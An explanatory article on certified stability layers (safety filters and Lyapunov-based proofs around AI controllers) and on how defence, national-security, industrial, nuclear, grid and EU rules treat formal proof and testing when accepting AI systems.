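# Certified stability layers for AI in defence, national security and critical infrastructure

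## What is a certified stability layer?

A certified stability layer is a component, usually a small one, that engineers place in or around an AI system that controls a machine. It comes with a mathematical proof that the machine will stay stable, or within stated limits, as long as stated assumptions hold. The AI does the difficult part of the job, such as choosing a flight path or adjusting a generator's output. The layer has the narrower task of keeping the machine out of conditions it could not recover from.

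The idea comes from control engineering, the discipline behind thermostats, cruise control and autopilots. Some of the mathematics is more than a century old, but the idea has drawn new interest because engineers often cannot verify a large neural network to the standard they apply to conventional control software.

### An aircraft holding altitude

*Automated Flight Control*, a chapter in a US Federal Aviation Administration handbook for pilots, describes how an autopilot holds altitude. When a pilot levels off at 5,000 feet and presses the altitude button, the autopilot takes the current barometric pressure as its target, since pressure falls with height. It calculates the pitch commands (nose up or nose down) that hold the aircraft at that pressure, and electromechanical devices called servos move the control surfaces.

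Control engineers call the aircraft the plant, meaning the physical thing under control. Its state is the set of numbers, such as height, rate of climb, pitch and airspeed, from which one can predict what it will do next, given the commands. The controller is the rule that turns the measured state into a command. The command changes the state, the sensors measure the change, and the controller computes a new command. This loop is called feedback. Because the plant and the controller affect each other, engineers have to analyse them together. Stability and safety are properties of the pair, so a controller can only be called safe for a specified plant.

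A controller can also work exactly as designed and still endanger the system it controls. Autopilots often have a mode that holds a chosen rate of climb, and the FAA warns that if the pilot sets a rate the engine cannot support, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall. Such an installation lacks a second component that compares the commanded climb rate with what the aircraft can sustain.

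### Stability and safety

In the everyday sense, an altitude hold is stable if the aircraft returns to its set height after a gust. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) distinguishes three grades of stability. The weakest requires that, for any chosen margin around the target height, an aircraft that starts close enough to the target stays within that margin. This still allows the aircraft to bob up and down forever. Asymptotic stability also requires the deviation to shrink to zero, so everyday stability needs at least this grade. Exponential stability further requires the deviation to shrink at least as fast as a constant times e^(−λt) for some positive λ. The starting states from which the aircraft returns to the target make up the region of attraction.

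Nobody can test every gust, so the standard proof uses a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity that behaves like energy: zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falling along every path the system can take. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, work through an example small enough to check by hand. Theirs is a mass on a spring with a damper, but it serves as a crude altitude hold if x₁ stands for height above the target and x₂ for rate of climb, both in scaled units. The controller commands a vertical acceleration of −x₁ − x₂, so it pushes the aircraft down when the aircraft is too high and when it is climbing. The Lyapunov function is

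V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

Differentiating V along the motion gives −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at rest. V therefore keeps falling towards zero, which it reaches only when the aircraft is level at the chosen altitude. This short calculation proves that the aircraft settles there from every possible starting point, if we ignore the limits on how hard the controls can push.

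In control engineering, safety means that the state never leaves a permitted region. Suppose this region is a square for the toy aircraft, with height error and climb rate both between −1 and 1. An aircraft that is 0.9 too high and climbing at 0.9 is within both limits, but even though the system is stable, its height error will pass 1 before the controller turns it round. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but cannot stop in time. Engineers therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains the states that break no limit now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the plant can stay within its limits for all future time.

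A Lyapunov function supplies such a set. In the example, the curve V = 1 is an ellipse inside the square, and since V cannot rise, an aircraft that starts inside the ellipse never leaves it. The same holds for every smaller value of V. This is why Dawson and colleagues say that every Lyapunov function implies a family of barrier functions, which engineers use to prove safety without proving stability. The ellipse leaves out some safe states in the square.

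A system can be safe without being stable. An aircraft that keeps wandering between 4,900 and 5,100 feet is safe if those are its limits, but it never settles. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) started with filters that keep a system within its constraints and had to add stability guarantees separately. They demonstrated the result on a driver-assistance task in which a car has to settle onto a reference path. Many components that might be called certified stability layers come with a proof of safety only, so it is worth checking which property has been proved.

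### Two senses of "certified"

In mathematics, a certificate is an object that proves a property. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define a safety certificate as a function whose existence guarantees that a system meets its safety specification, or that some controller can make it do so. With a certificate, an engineer can prove safety by checking a condition at each point of the state space, as in the algebra above, instead of reasoning about every path the system could take. That check may still take a lot of computation, and Wang and colleagues note that their use of the word "certificate" does not imply that the check is efficient.

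Stability has to hold at every point of a continuous region, but a neural network learns from a finite set of samples, as *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) points out. Behaving well on all its training examples is therefore not enough to certify a network. "Certified" has this mathematical sense in titles such as *Certified Neural Network Control Architectures* (2025) and does not refer to approval by a regulator.

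The other sense is an authority's approval. For Hobbs and colleagues, certification determines whether a system conforms to criteria or standards for a class of similar systems. They distinguish it from three neighbouring activities:

- To verify a system is to determine whether it meets its requirements. A proof that the altitude hold never strays more than 100 feet from its target is verification.
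- To validate a system is to ask whether it meets the needs of its users, and so whether 100 feet was the right figure in the first place.
- Assurance is justified confidence, resting on evidence from development, that the system works as intended.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows how makers of critical systems fit these activities together. Engineers first identify the hazards, such as an aircraft pitching down without a command. They then write safety requirements to address those hazards, and validate the requirements by establishing that they eliminate or mitigate every hazard. They verify the design and the software only after that. An assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a safety claim, then supports the decision on whether the aircraft may enter service.

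A mathematical certificate is part of the verification step. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from failed verification. They trace the failures to requirements validation and cite the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. With learned components, however, verification becomes hard, because engineers seldom understand how a trained network will behave in every circumstance. A certificate addresses only this difficulty and cannot supply a missing requirement.

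In civil aviation, a layer can be certified in the sense of having its own proof, but it cannot have its own FAA certification. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

### Where the proof can sit

Engineers can attach the proof to a filter, to the neural network or to the software platform.

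A filter sits between the AI and the plant and passes, alters or replaces each command before it reaches the actuators. The proof covers the filter and the plant but not the AI. Hobbs and colleagues stress that engineers therefore do not have to repeat the proof when someone changes the AI.

A proof can also concern the neural network itself. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) uses a Lyapunov function to certify the stability of the loop between a neural network controller and the system it controls. This approach doesn't need a separate component to intervene, but the proof holds for one trained network, and retraining it requires a new proof.

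The software platform is the operating system and program code that run the network and the filter. Proofs about the network or the filter assume that the computer carries out the design as written, and a proof about this code shows that it does.

### Names in the literature

"Certified stability layer" is a description, not an established term, and a reader who looks for the research under that phrase will miss most of it. Hobbs and colleagues, who write of run-time assurance, remark that people in many fields have reinvented the idea independently. They collect its aliases, which include "sandboxing" and "emergency braking". The commonest names fall into groups:

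| What the name refers to | Names in use |
|---|---|
| The layer, when it checks commands | run-time assurance, safety filter, Simplex architecture, active set invariance filter, shield, guard |
| The AI, human or complex program whose commands it checks (the primary controller) | advanced, nominal, unverified or complex controller |
| The simple controller held in reserve (the backup controller) | recovery, reversionary, safety or verified controller; fallback policy |
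| A network that carries its own proof | Lyapunov-stable neural controller, certified neural controller |

Some of these names refer to designs that work differently. A Simplex design switches from the primary controller to the backup, while an active set invariance filter adjusts the command gradually. A recovery controller hands control back as soon as the emergency is over, whereas a reversionary controller finishes the task itself, perhaps less well.

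Other papers name the layer after the mathematics it uses. *Safety with Agency* (2025) lists Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, control barrier functions, model predictive control and Lyapunov methods as families of safety filter. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs that rely on a backup controller: backup control barrier functions, model predictive shielding and one called gatekeeper.

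### Which AI systems fit

The idea fits an AI system directly when the system's output is a command to a physical process. Such a process has a state that sensors can measure or estimate, equations that predict how the state will change, and limits that engineers can write as inequalities. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that a filter has to meet every control deadline, use sufficiently fresh estimates of the state, and have a feasible alternative ready when it rejects a command. Hobbs and colleagues list applications in road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft, spacecraft, manipulator arms and propulsion. They advise against a layer where a simple controller would meet the requirements. They also say the layer may be a needless complication where the system is not critical to safety or to the mission, since it adds cost and more parts that can fail.

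Certified stability layers are poorly suited to systems that produce text or advice. Engineers have no equations that predict what a reader will do after reading a paragraph of an intelligence summary, and no agreed way to define which paragraphs are harmful. Bloomfield and Rushby see a further difficulty with foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Developers intend these models for a wide range of applications, so they cannot describe the environment or its hazards in advance and must leave that work to whoever builds the application.

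Some researchers still want to carry the method over. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) sketches a hypothetical dialogue in which a filter would reword an AI assistant's instruction to specify a microwave-safe bowl, and presents this as an opportunity for research.

Whether a layer fits depends on how the model's output is used, not on the type of model. If a language model sends settings to a pump, a filter can work with it as with any other primary controller, because the filter uses only the pump's state and the proposed command. If the same model advises a human operator, the operator is the primary controller, and the filter can check the operator's commands but not the advice behind them.

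## What must be shown before an AI system is accepted in defence or critical infrastructure?

Even when an engineer has proved that a filter keeps a drone or a pump within its limits, an official must still accept the machine, under rules that differ by sector. The US rules on autonomous weapons rely on testing and review by senior officials. Military safety engineers and infrastructure regulators start from the hazards, and expect more evidence where a failure would do more harm. Hardly any of these rules require a formal proof, but several allow one, and some explicitly favour designs in which a simple, independent component limits a complicated one.

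### US approval of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), the main US text on autonomy in weapons, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Some classes are exempt, including weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack.

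At the first review the officials examine the design, a preliminary legal review and the plans for testing. At the second they verify, among other things, that:

- tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, have assessed the weapon's performance and reliability;
- the developers have demonstrated that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- protections against accidents, tampering and cyber-attack are in place, together with monitoring for changes in the weapon's inputs, surroundings and use;
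- trained operators can understand its status and switch its functions on and off.

The directive's standard is "sufficient confidence". It sets no numerical failure rate and does not mention formal proof. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. The under secretary for research oversees the development of new verification methods and of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A developer can therefore take a stability proof to that office, but the directive has no provision for giving it credit.

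A filter is well suited to the directive's requirement that a weapon complete an engagement within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or ask the operator. Time and position are measurable, so engineers could prove that a filter keeps a drone inside a boundary, but they could not prove in the same way that the vehicle below is an enemy tank. Nor would a proof show whether operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which the directive also requires. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* points out that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that US diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague.

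A proof about the filter suits the demand for fast reprogramming because it still holds when the network changes. The Department of Defense also requires further testing after changes, to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. Keeping the filter unchanged makes that easier to argue, but it doesn't guarantee a lighter review, since a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms can still require the senior officials to review it again.

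The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. A surveillance drone with a neural flight controller needs no approval under it, but the safety and airworthiness rules below still apply. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive also does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in using armed drones.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (formerly the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security, and the deadline fell in early September. This section describes the requirements in the January 2023 text, so anyone preparing a submission should check whether a newer version has replaced it.

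### Operational testing in the US

In operational testing, military testers try a system under conditions close to those of real use. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in effect since 9 December 2024, contains the procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Much of it concerns data. Developers train the model on one set of data, tune it on a second and measure the finished model on a third, which they share with the testers. The testers also keep an independent set that the developers never see. It has no examples in common with the other three and includes unfamiliar cases and erroneous inputs. If a vehicle-recognition system were trained only on images from a desert, for example, the independent set might include vehicles in snow.

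The programme must also supply a model card, which briefly describes the model's abilities and limits, and a data card, which describes where its data came from. Its test strategy must cover the safety of critical AI functions and include a plan for monitoring the system in service. The metrics named in the manual are accuracy, precision and recall, which suit a system that sorts images into classes. They give little information about a controller, whose errors matter because of how they affect the machine over the following seconds.

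A proof could still be useful under these procedures. Testers must define the operational space, which is the range of conditions in which the system will work, and develop a rationale for its performance across all of it. A stability proof covers every state in a stated region, whereas tests only sample the space. But the manual does not mention formal proof, and the methods that the Department of Defense lists are all forms of testing: trying combinations of inputs, feeding in random and unexpected data, and comparing the outputs of similar programs.

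The manual calls on testers to support ways of disengaging a fielded system, or of returning it to an earlier version or a "safer mode", when its performance becomes a problem. This resembles a backup controller, but the manual does not require evidence that the change to the safer mode will come early enough to save the machine.

The manual's procedures exclude reinforcement learning and generative AI until methods for testing them mature. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error from a reward. Engineers commonly train neural controllers this way, so many of the systems that most need a stability layer fall outside the manual.

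The Department of Defense has published guidance for the earlier tests done during development. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) appeared in February, and a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) followed in September.

### US military system safety

Accidents are covered by a separate standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, which sets system-safety rules for US military equipment. Engineers list a system's hazards and rate each by probability and by severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They reduce the risks, and a designated official formally accepts what remains. Hazards from AI and autonomy must go through the same process, as AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* explains.

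Engineers can seldom put a credible probability on a programming error, so for software they ask how much control it has instead. In the first category, the software controls hazardous equipment with no possibility of a planned intervention to stop an accident. In the second, independent safety mechanisms have time to detect the problem and intervene. In the third, another component has to complete each command, and redundant, independent mechanisms deal with every defined hazardous condition. The category and the severity of the hazard together determine how rigorously engineers must examine the software.

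Suppose a neural network flies a large drone whose crash could kill people. In the first category, the network needs the most rigorous treatment: analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, followed by in-depth safety testing. Code analysis reveals little about a neural network, because its behaviour depends on millions of trained numbers. If engineers put a filter around the network and can justify the third category, the rigour drops by one level and the standard no longer requires analysis of the network's code. The filter's own code then needs the strictest examination, but a small program can pass it. For a catastrophic hazard, the second category requires the same top level of rigour as the first. The proof alone does not change the category, so a proved filter helps most when it comes with redundancy.

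MIL-STD-882E does not specify how much weight engineers should give a proof. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) makes the more general criticism that the standard provides little definition of specific risk-rated mitigation strategies. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a slide deck on the certificates that US Army equipment needs before release, describes current safety requirements as "likely not adapted" to AI-enabled systems.

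GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the change of 27 September 2023 as the latest version. DeLuca's 2024 slides describe a joint working group assigned to review and update the standard. No replacement had reached everyday use by 1 May 2026, the date of the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026). This supplement, for an Air Force test organisation, still takes its software categories from MIL-STD-882E, though it is stricter in places and treats a "serious" software risk as high.

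### Airworthiness

The US military services judge the airworthiness of their own aircraft. They share a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C (2014), which pairs each criterion with a standard and a method of showing compliance. Stability has long been one of the criteria, and the evidence for it is partly mathematical.

Flight-control engineers traditionally calculate stability margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's response could grow before the aircraft became unstable, and the phase margin is how much extra lag the loop could tolerate. A common requirement, found in the military flight-control specification SAE AS94900, is a gain margin of 6 decibels, or a factor of about two, and a phase margin of 45 degrees. These figures come from linear models, in which doubling the input doubles the output. A neural controller can respond strongly in one state and weakly in another, so it has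 no single gain or phase to measure. An applicant can approximate the controller with a linear model at many flight conditions, or can offer another argument, such as a Lyapunov function, but must then persuade the authority that this argument is equivalent.

Two civil documents can help with that. ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes how to use run-time assurance to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems with complex functions. It is the closest thing in aviation to a standard for certified stability layers. RTCA DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main civil standard for airborne software, explains how an applicant may use formal methods in place of some reviews and tests. It applies to the program code, so it suits a small filter much better than a large network.

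### The UK's rules on dependable AI

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published by Britain's Ministry of Defence in November 2024, puts into practice five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022. The principle closest to stability is reliability, which requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Project teams must assess and manage an AI system's risks throughout its life, and riskier projects need higher-level approval. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI.

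JSP 936 adds to the existing safety rules. Defence Standard 00-056 already requires a contractor to present a safety case, which is an assurance case that the system is safe in a given use and environment. A proof about a filter can serve as evidence for one claim in that case, but the contractor still has to justify the model of the aircraft or vehicle on which the proof depends.

The UK Ministry of Defence once required formal methods for safety-critical software, under Defence Standard 00-55, which it issued in interim form in 1991. In 2004 it moved to a standard that sets safety goals and lets the contractor choose the evidence. This is a rare case of a defence authority making mathematical proof compulsory and later dropping the requirement.

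### What national-security users add

A US government system also needs an authority to operate, which is an official's approval to run that system after an assessment of its security risks. For national security systems, which include military and intelligence networks, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets requirements at least equal to those for other federal systems and confirms the director of the National Security Agency as their National Manager. The approval concerns the security of the computers and data, so an official could grant it without a stability proof, or refuse it because the operating system is insecure, however good the proof. A filter's code becomes part of the system, so it must also pass the assessment.

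Some recent changes make approvals easier to reuse. A September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone equipment, reported in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, bars the military services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If the AI behind a filter changed but the filter did not, the need for a new review would depend on whether reviewers accept that the filter contains the risk.

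Another new rule applies to the filter's code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified input. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

Secrecy also affects the evidence. A stability proof needs a model of the plant and bounds on disturbances such as wind or jamming. If an aircraft's true performance is classified, only engineers with the right clearance can state or check those assumptions. Developers are deliberately denied access to the independent test data. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, so a supplier may not be able to read every policy that governs its product.

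NSPM-11 also requires national-security users to assure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines robustness as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A stability proof cannot establish this, because it holds only while its assumptions do. "Controllability" here means the ability to monitor and correct a system, which a filter can directly support. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that could change a filter's limits remotely would probably breach this requirement, so the government would need control over those settings.

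The same memorandum gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI. White House officials review the methods before any publication. The methods may or may not define a role for formal proof.

Outsiders see little of how officials apply these rules. In its introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the Council on Foreign Relations notes that NSPM-11 places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. Human Rights Watch has urged the Pentagon to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent.

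In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Still, Directive 3000.09 also makes monitoring a condition for fielding, and monitoring is needed to notice when the assumptions behind a filter's proof no longer hold, at which point the proof loses its value.

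### Safety integrity levels in industry

Industrial safety engineers work with numerical targets. IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each SIL applies to a safety function, such as shutting a valve before a vessel bursts, and not to the whole plant or to an AI model in isolation.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use | Highest permitted rate, as one failure in about | Chance of failure on demand, for functions in rare use |
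|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ |

Rare use means no more than one demand a year. The more often an AI controller relies on its filter, the more reliable the filter must be. Suppose a water company will tolerate one burst vessel in 5,000 years, and its controller drives the pressure too high once in ten years. The filter may then fail on one demand in 500, a probability of 0.002, which is SIL 2. If the controller instead does so every week, the filter is in frequent use, so the hourly failure rate applies. One failure in 5,000 years is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is SIL 3.

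IEC 61508 lets a company leave the ordinary controller without a safety integrity level (SIL), provided that it does not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for that controller. The company can then treat the AI as unproven and assign the safety function to a separate component, as in run-time assurance. This avoids having to show by testing that a neural network has a very low failure rate. The component must be independent of the AI, because the failure of a shared sensor or computer could disable both.

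The figures in the table concern random failures, mainly of hardware. Software errors are systematic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure each time. For these errors, the standard lists development techniques and grades them by SIL. The 2010 edition recommends formal proof for verifying software at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4. Developers who omit a highly recommended technique have to justify the omission. This is the strongest official encouragement of proof among the main texts discussed here, but it is not a requirement. The same edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

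ISO and IEC have begun to address the questions about AI that IEC 61508 leaves open. Their technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review the first class under existing safety standards. The second class needs additional methods to show that it has the desired properties, and no adequate methods are known for the third. The report also discusses a supervision function, or safety filter, that keeps an AI system's behaviour within safe limits. No one can certify a product against a technical report, because it contains no requirements. A joint group has been drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to contain them.

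### Nuclear and electricity regulators

Nuclear regulators already separate control from protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's general design criteria require a reactor's protection system, which shuts it down in an emergency, to stay effective when a part of the control system fails. An AI that adjusted a pump during normal running would be part of the control system, and the independent protection system would limit the harm it could do. A proposal to put AI inside the protection system would have to meet much stricter requirements.

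In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly advise developers to consider the consequences of an AI failure and how autonomously the AI acts. They say the design of the surrounding system can contain failures, and they expect developers to apply established safety engineering while AI-specific standards are still lacking. The paper is advisory and does not change any of the three countries' regulations.

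British practice shows that a nuclear regulator can count mathematical proof as evidence of safety. For computer-based safety systems, the Office for Nuclear Regulation looks for evidence of high-quality development and, separately, for independent checks of the finished product. In the 1990s, the independent checks on the Sizewell B reactor's protection software included mathematical analysis of the code against its specification. That was conventional software with a written specification for every function, and neural networks normally lack such a specification.

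Electricity regulators in North America have no equivalent rule for AI used in control. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, which become mandatory in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The standards apply to functions regardless of the technology behind them. One standard, PRC-012-2, covers remedial action schemes, which automatically trip generators or disconnect customers to protect the grid. The owner has to submit a scheme for review before putting it into service, and planners then reassess it at least every five years, including the effect of a malfunction in a single component. An AI that performed this function would need the same review. NERC's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations* (2024) treats AI mainly as support for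 human operators.

### Guidance on AI in operational technology

Water, gas and manufacturing companies often have no regulator that approves individual control algorithms. The most direct official advice for them is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment.

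The agencies group their advice under four principles: understand AI and its risks, decide whether it is justified for each use, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safety. They recommend that operators test AI before it reaches live equipment, keep a person responsible for decisions, and retain a way to bypass the AI or let it fail safely. They especially doubt that large language models are suitable for safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies do not ask for mathematical proof. An operator could use a safety filter as the fail-safe mechanism, but the agencies do not say how to show that it works.

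### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep logs and technical documentation, and make human oversight possible. The system must also have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, and the Act does not mention formal proof. Providers of these infrastructure systems assess their own compliance, without an outside body.

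It is less clear which part of a filtered system the Act covers. Its definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could apply to a neural network that runs a gas compressor. However, an explanatory recital describes safety components of infrastructure as protective devices that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. A filter fits that description better than the main controller does. But a filter that consists only of fixed equations written by engineers is probably not an AI system under the Act, so the Act's rules would not apply to it. A company needs to know which component is covered before it decides which component's documents to prepare.

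These duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*The National Law Review*, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). The infrastructure duties now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2028.

The Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. A controller built only for an army's drones is therefore exempt. If the manufacturer also sells that controller to a civilian electricity company, the Act applies to the civilian use.

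### Where formal proof counts

None of the main texts above makes formal proof a general condition for accepting an AI system. The table shows which texts recommend or accept formal proof and which do not mention it. If a text does not mention it, an applicant may still submit a proof, but has no assurance that it will replace any test.

| Sector | Authority and main text | Evidence demanded | Formal proof |
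|---|---|---|---|
| US autonomous weapons | Senior defence officials, Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests, legal review, human control, monitoring, fast reprogramming | Not mentioned |
| US military AI in operational testing | Military test organisations, DoDM 5000.101 | Independent test data, model and data cards, monitoring plan | Not mentioned |
| US military system safety | Officials who accept risk, MIL-STD-882E | Hazard analysis, software analysis and testing by level of rigour | Not required; can support the analysis |
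| US military aircraft | Airworthiness authorities of the services, MIL-HDBK-516C | Compliance with each criterion, including stability margins | Not required; DO-333 offers a route for software |
| US national security systems | Authorising officials, under White House and NSA policy | Security assessment and approval of each system | Not required |
| UK defence | Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 and Defence Standard 00-056 | AI risk assessment, safety case | Not required; can support the safety case |
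| Industrial safety systems | Safety assessors, IEC 61508 | Failure targets and development techniques by SIL | Recommended at SIL 2 and 3, highly recommended at SIL 4 |
| Nuclear power | National regulators, such as the NRC and ONR | Independent protection, high-quality development, safety analysis | Accepted as supporting evidence in the UK |
| North American electricity grid | NERC and FERC, reliability standards such as PRC-012-2 | Review before service and periodic reassessment | Not mentioned |
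| Other operational technology | CISA and partner agencies, voluntary principles | Testing, human responsibility, a fail-safe or bypass | Not mentioned |
| EU critical infrastructure | AI Act, duties from 2 December 2027 | Risk management, documentation, oversight, robustness | Not mentioned |

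## Why do these sectors ask for proof as well as testing?

Although the rules seldom require formal proof, engineers in defence and infrastructure still produce it, for four main reasons. Testing would take impractically long to establish a very low failure rate. An enemy can search for inputs that the tests missed. AI software changes faster than anyone can retest it. And nobody can stage a war or the collapse of a power grid to test a system. Each argument holds only under certain conditions, and some safety engineers think the greater danger comes from things that proofs don't cover.

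### How long a test would have to last

Suppose a controller fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If it does, testers can rule out with 95% confidence any failure rate that would have made this less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/n, so 3,000 hours without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about one per 1,000 hours.

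Commercial aviation has a far harder target. Hobbs and colleagues note that a failure there counts as "extremely improbable" only at a rate of about one per billion flight hours. The table shows how long a test without failures would have to run for several targets, first with one aircraft flying day and night and then with a fleet that flies 300,000 hours a year.

| Target: at most one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft | Fleet |
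|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 10 years |
| 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 100 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 10,000 years |

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, is the classic statement of this argument. They also examined two shortcuts, one of which is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In their data, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

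The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a vote among their outputs. If the versions failed independently, three moderately reliable programs would make one extremely reliable system. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would have if the versions had failed independently. For very reliable systems, testing cannot establish that the versions fail independently. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test will probably not show it.

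The statistical argument is much weaker when the target is modest. If an army accepts one crash per 100,000 hours from a drone that flies over empty country, the fleet in the table could demonstrate this in a year. Rarely used functions are easier still to test, because testers can count demands instead of hours. To show that a shutdown function fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, which corresponds to SIL 3, they need about 3,000 demands without a failure, which they may be able to simulate in days. Butler and Finelli allow for this exception, but point out that it doesn't help with a flight controller, which takes ten or more inputs per second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers who can measure software reliability should do so, since they may otherwise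 miss chances to reduce risk.

These calculations also assume that the test resembles real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says that tests of AI have to include every relevant kind of situation in realistic proportions, and that checking this is the real challenge of testing AI systems.

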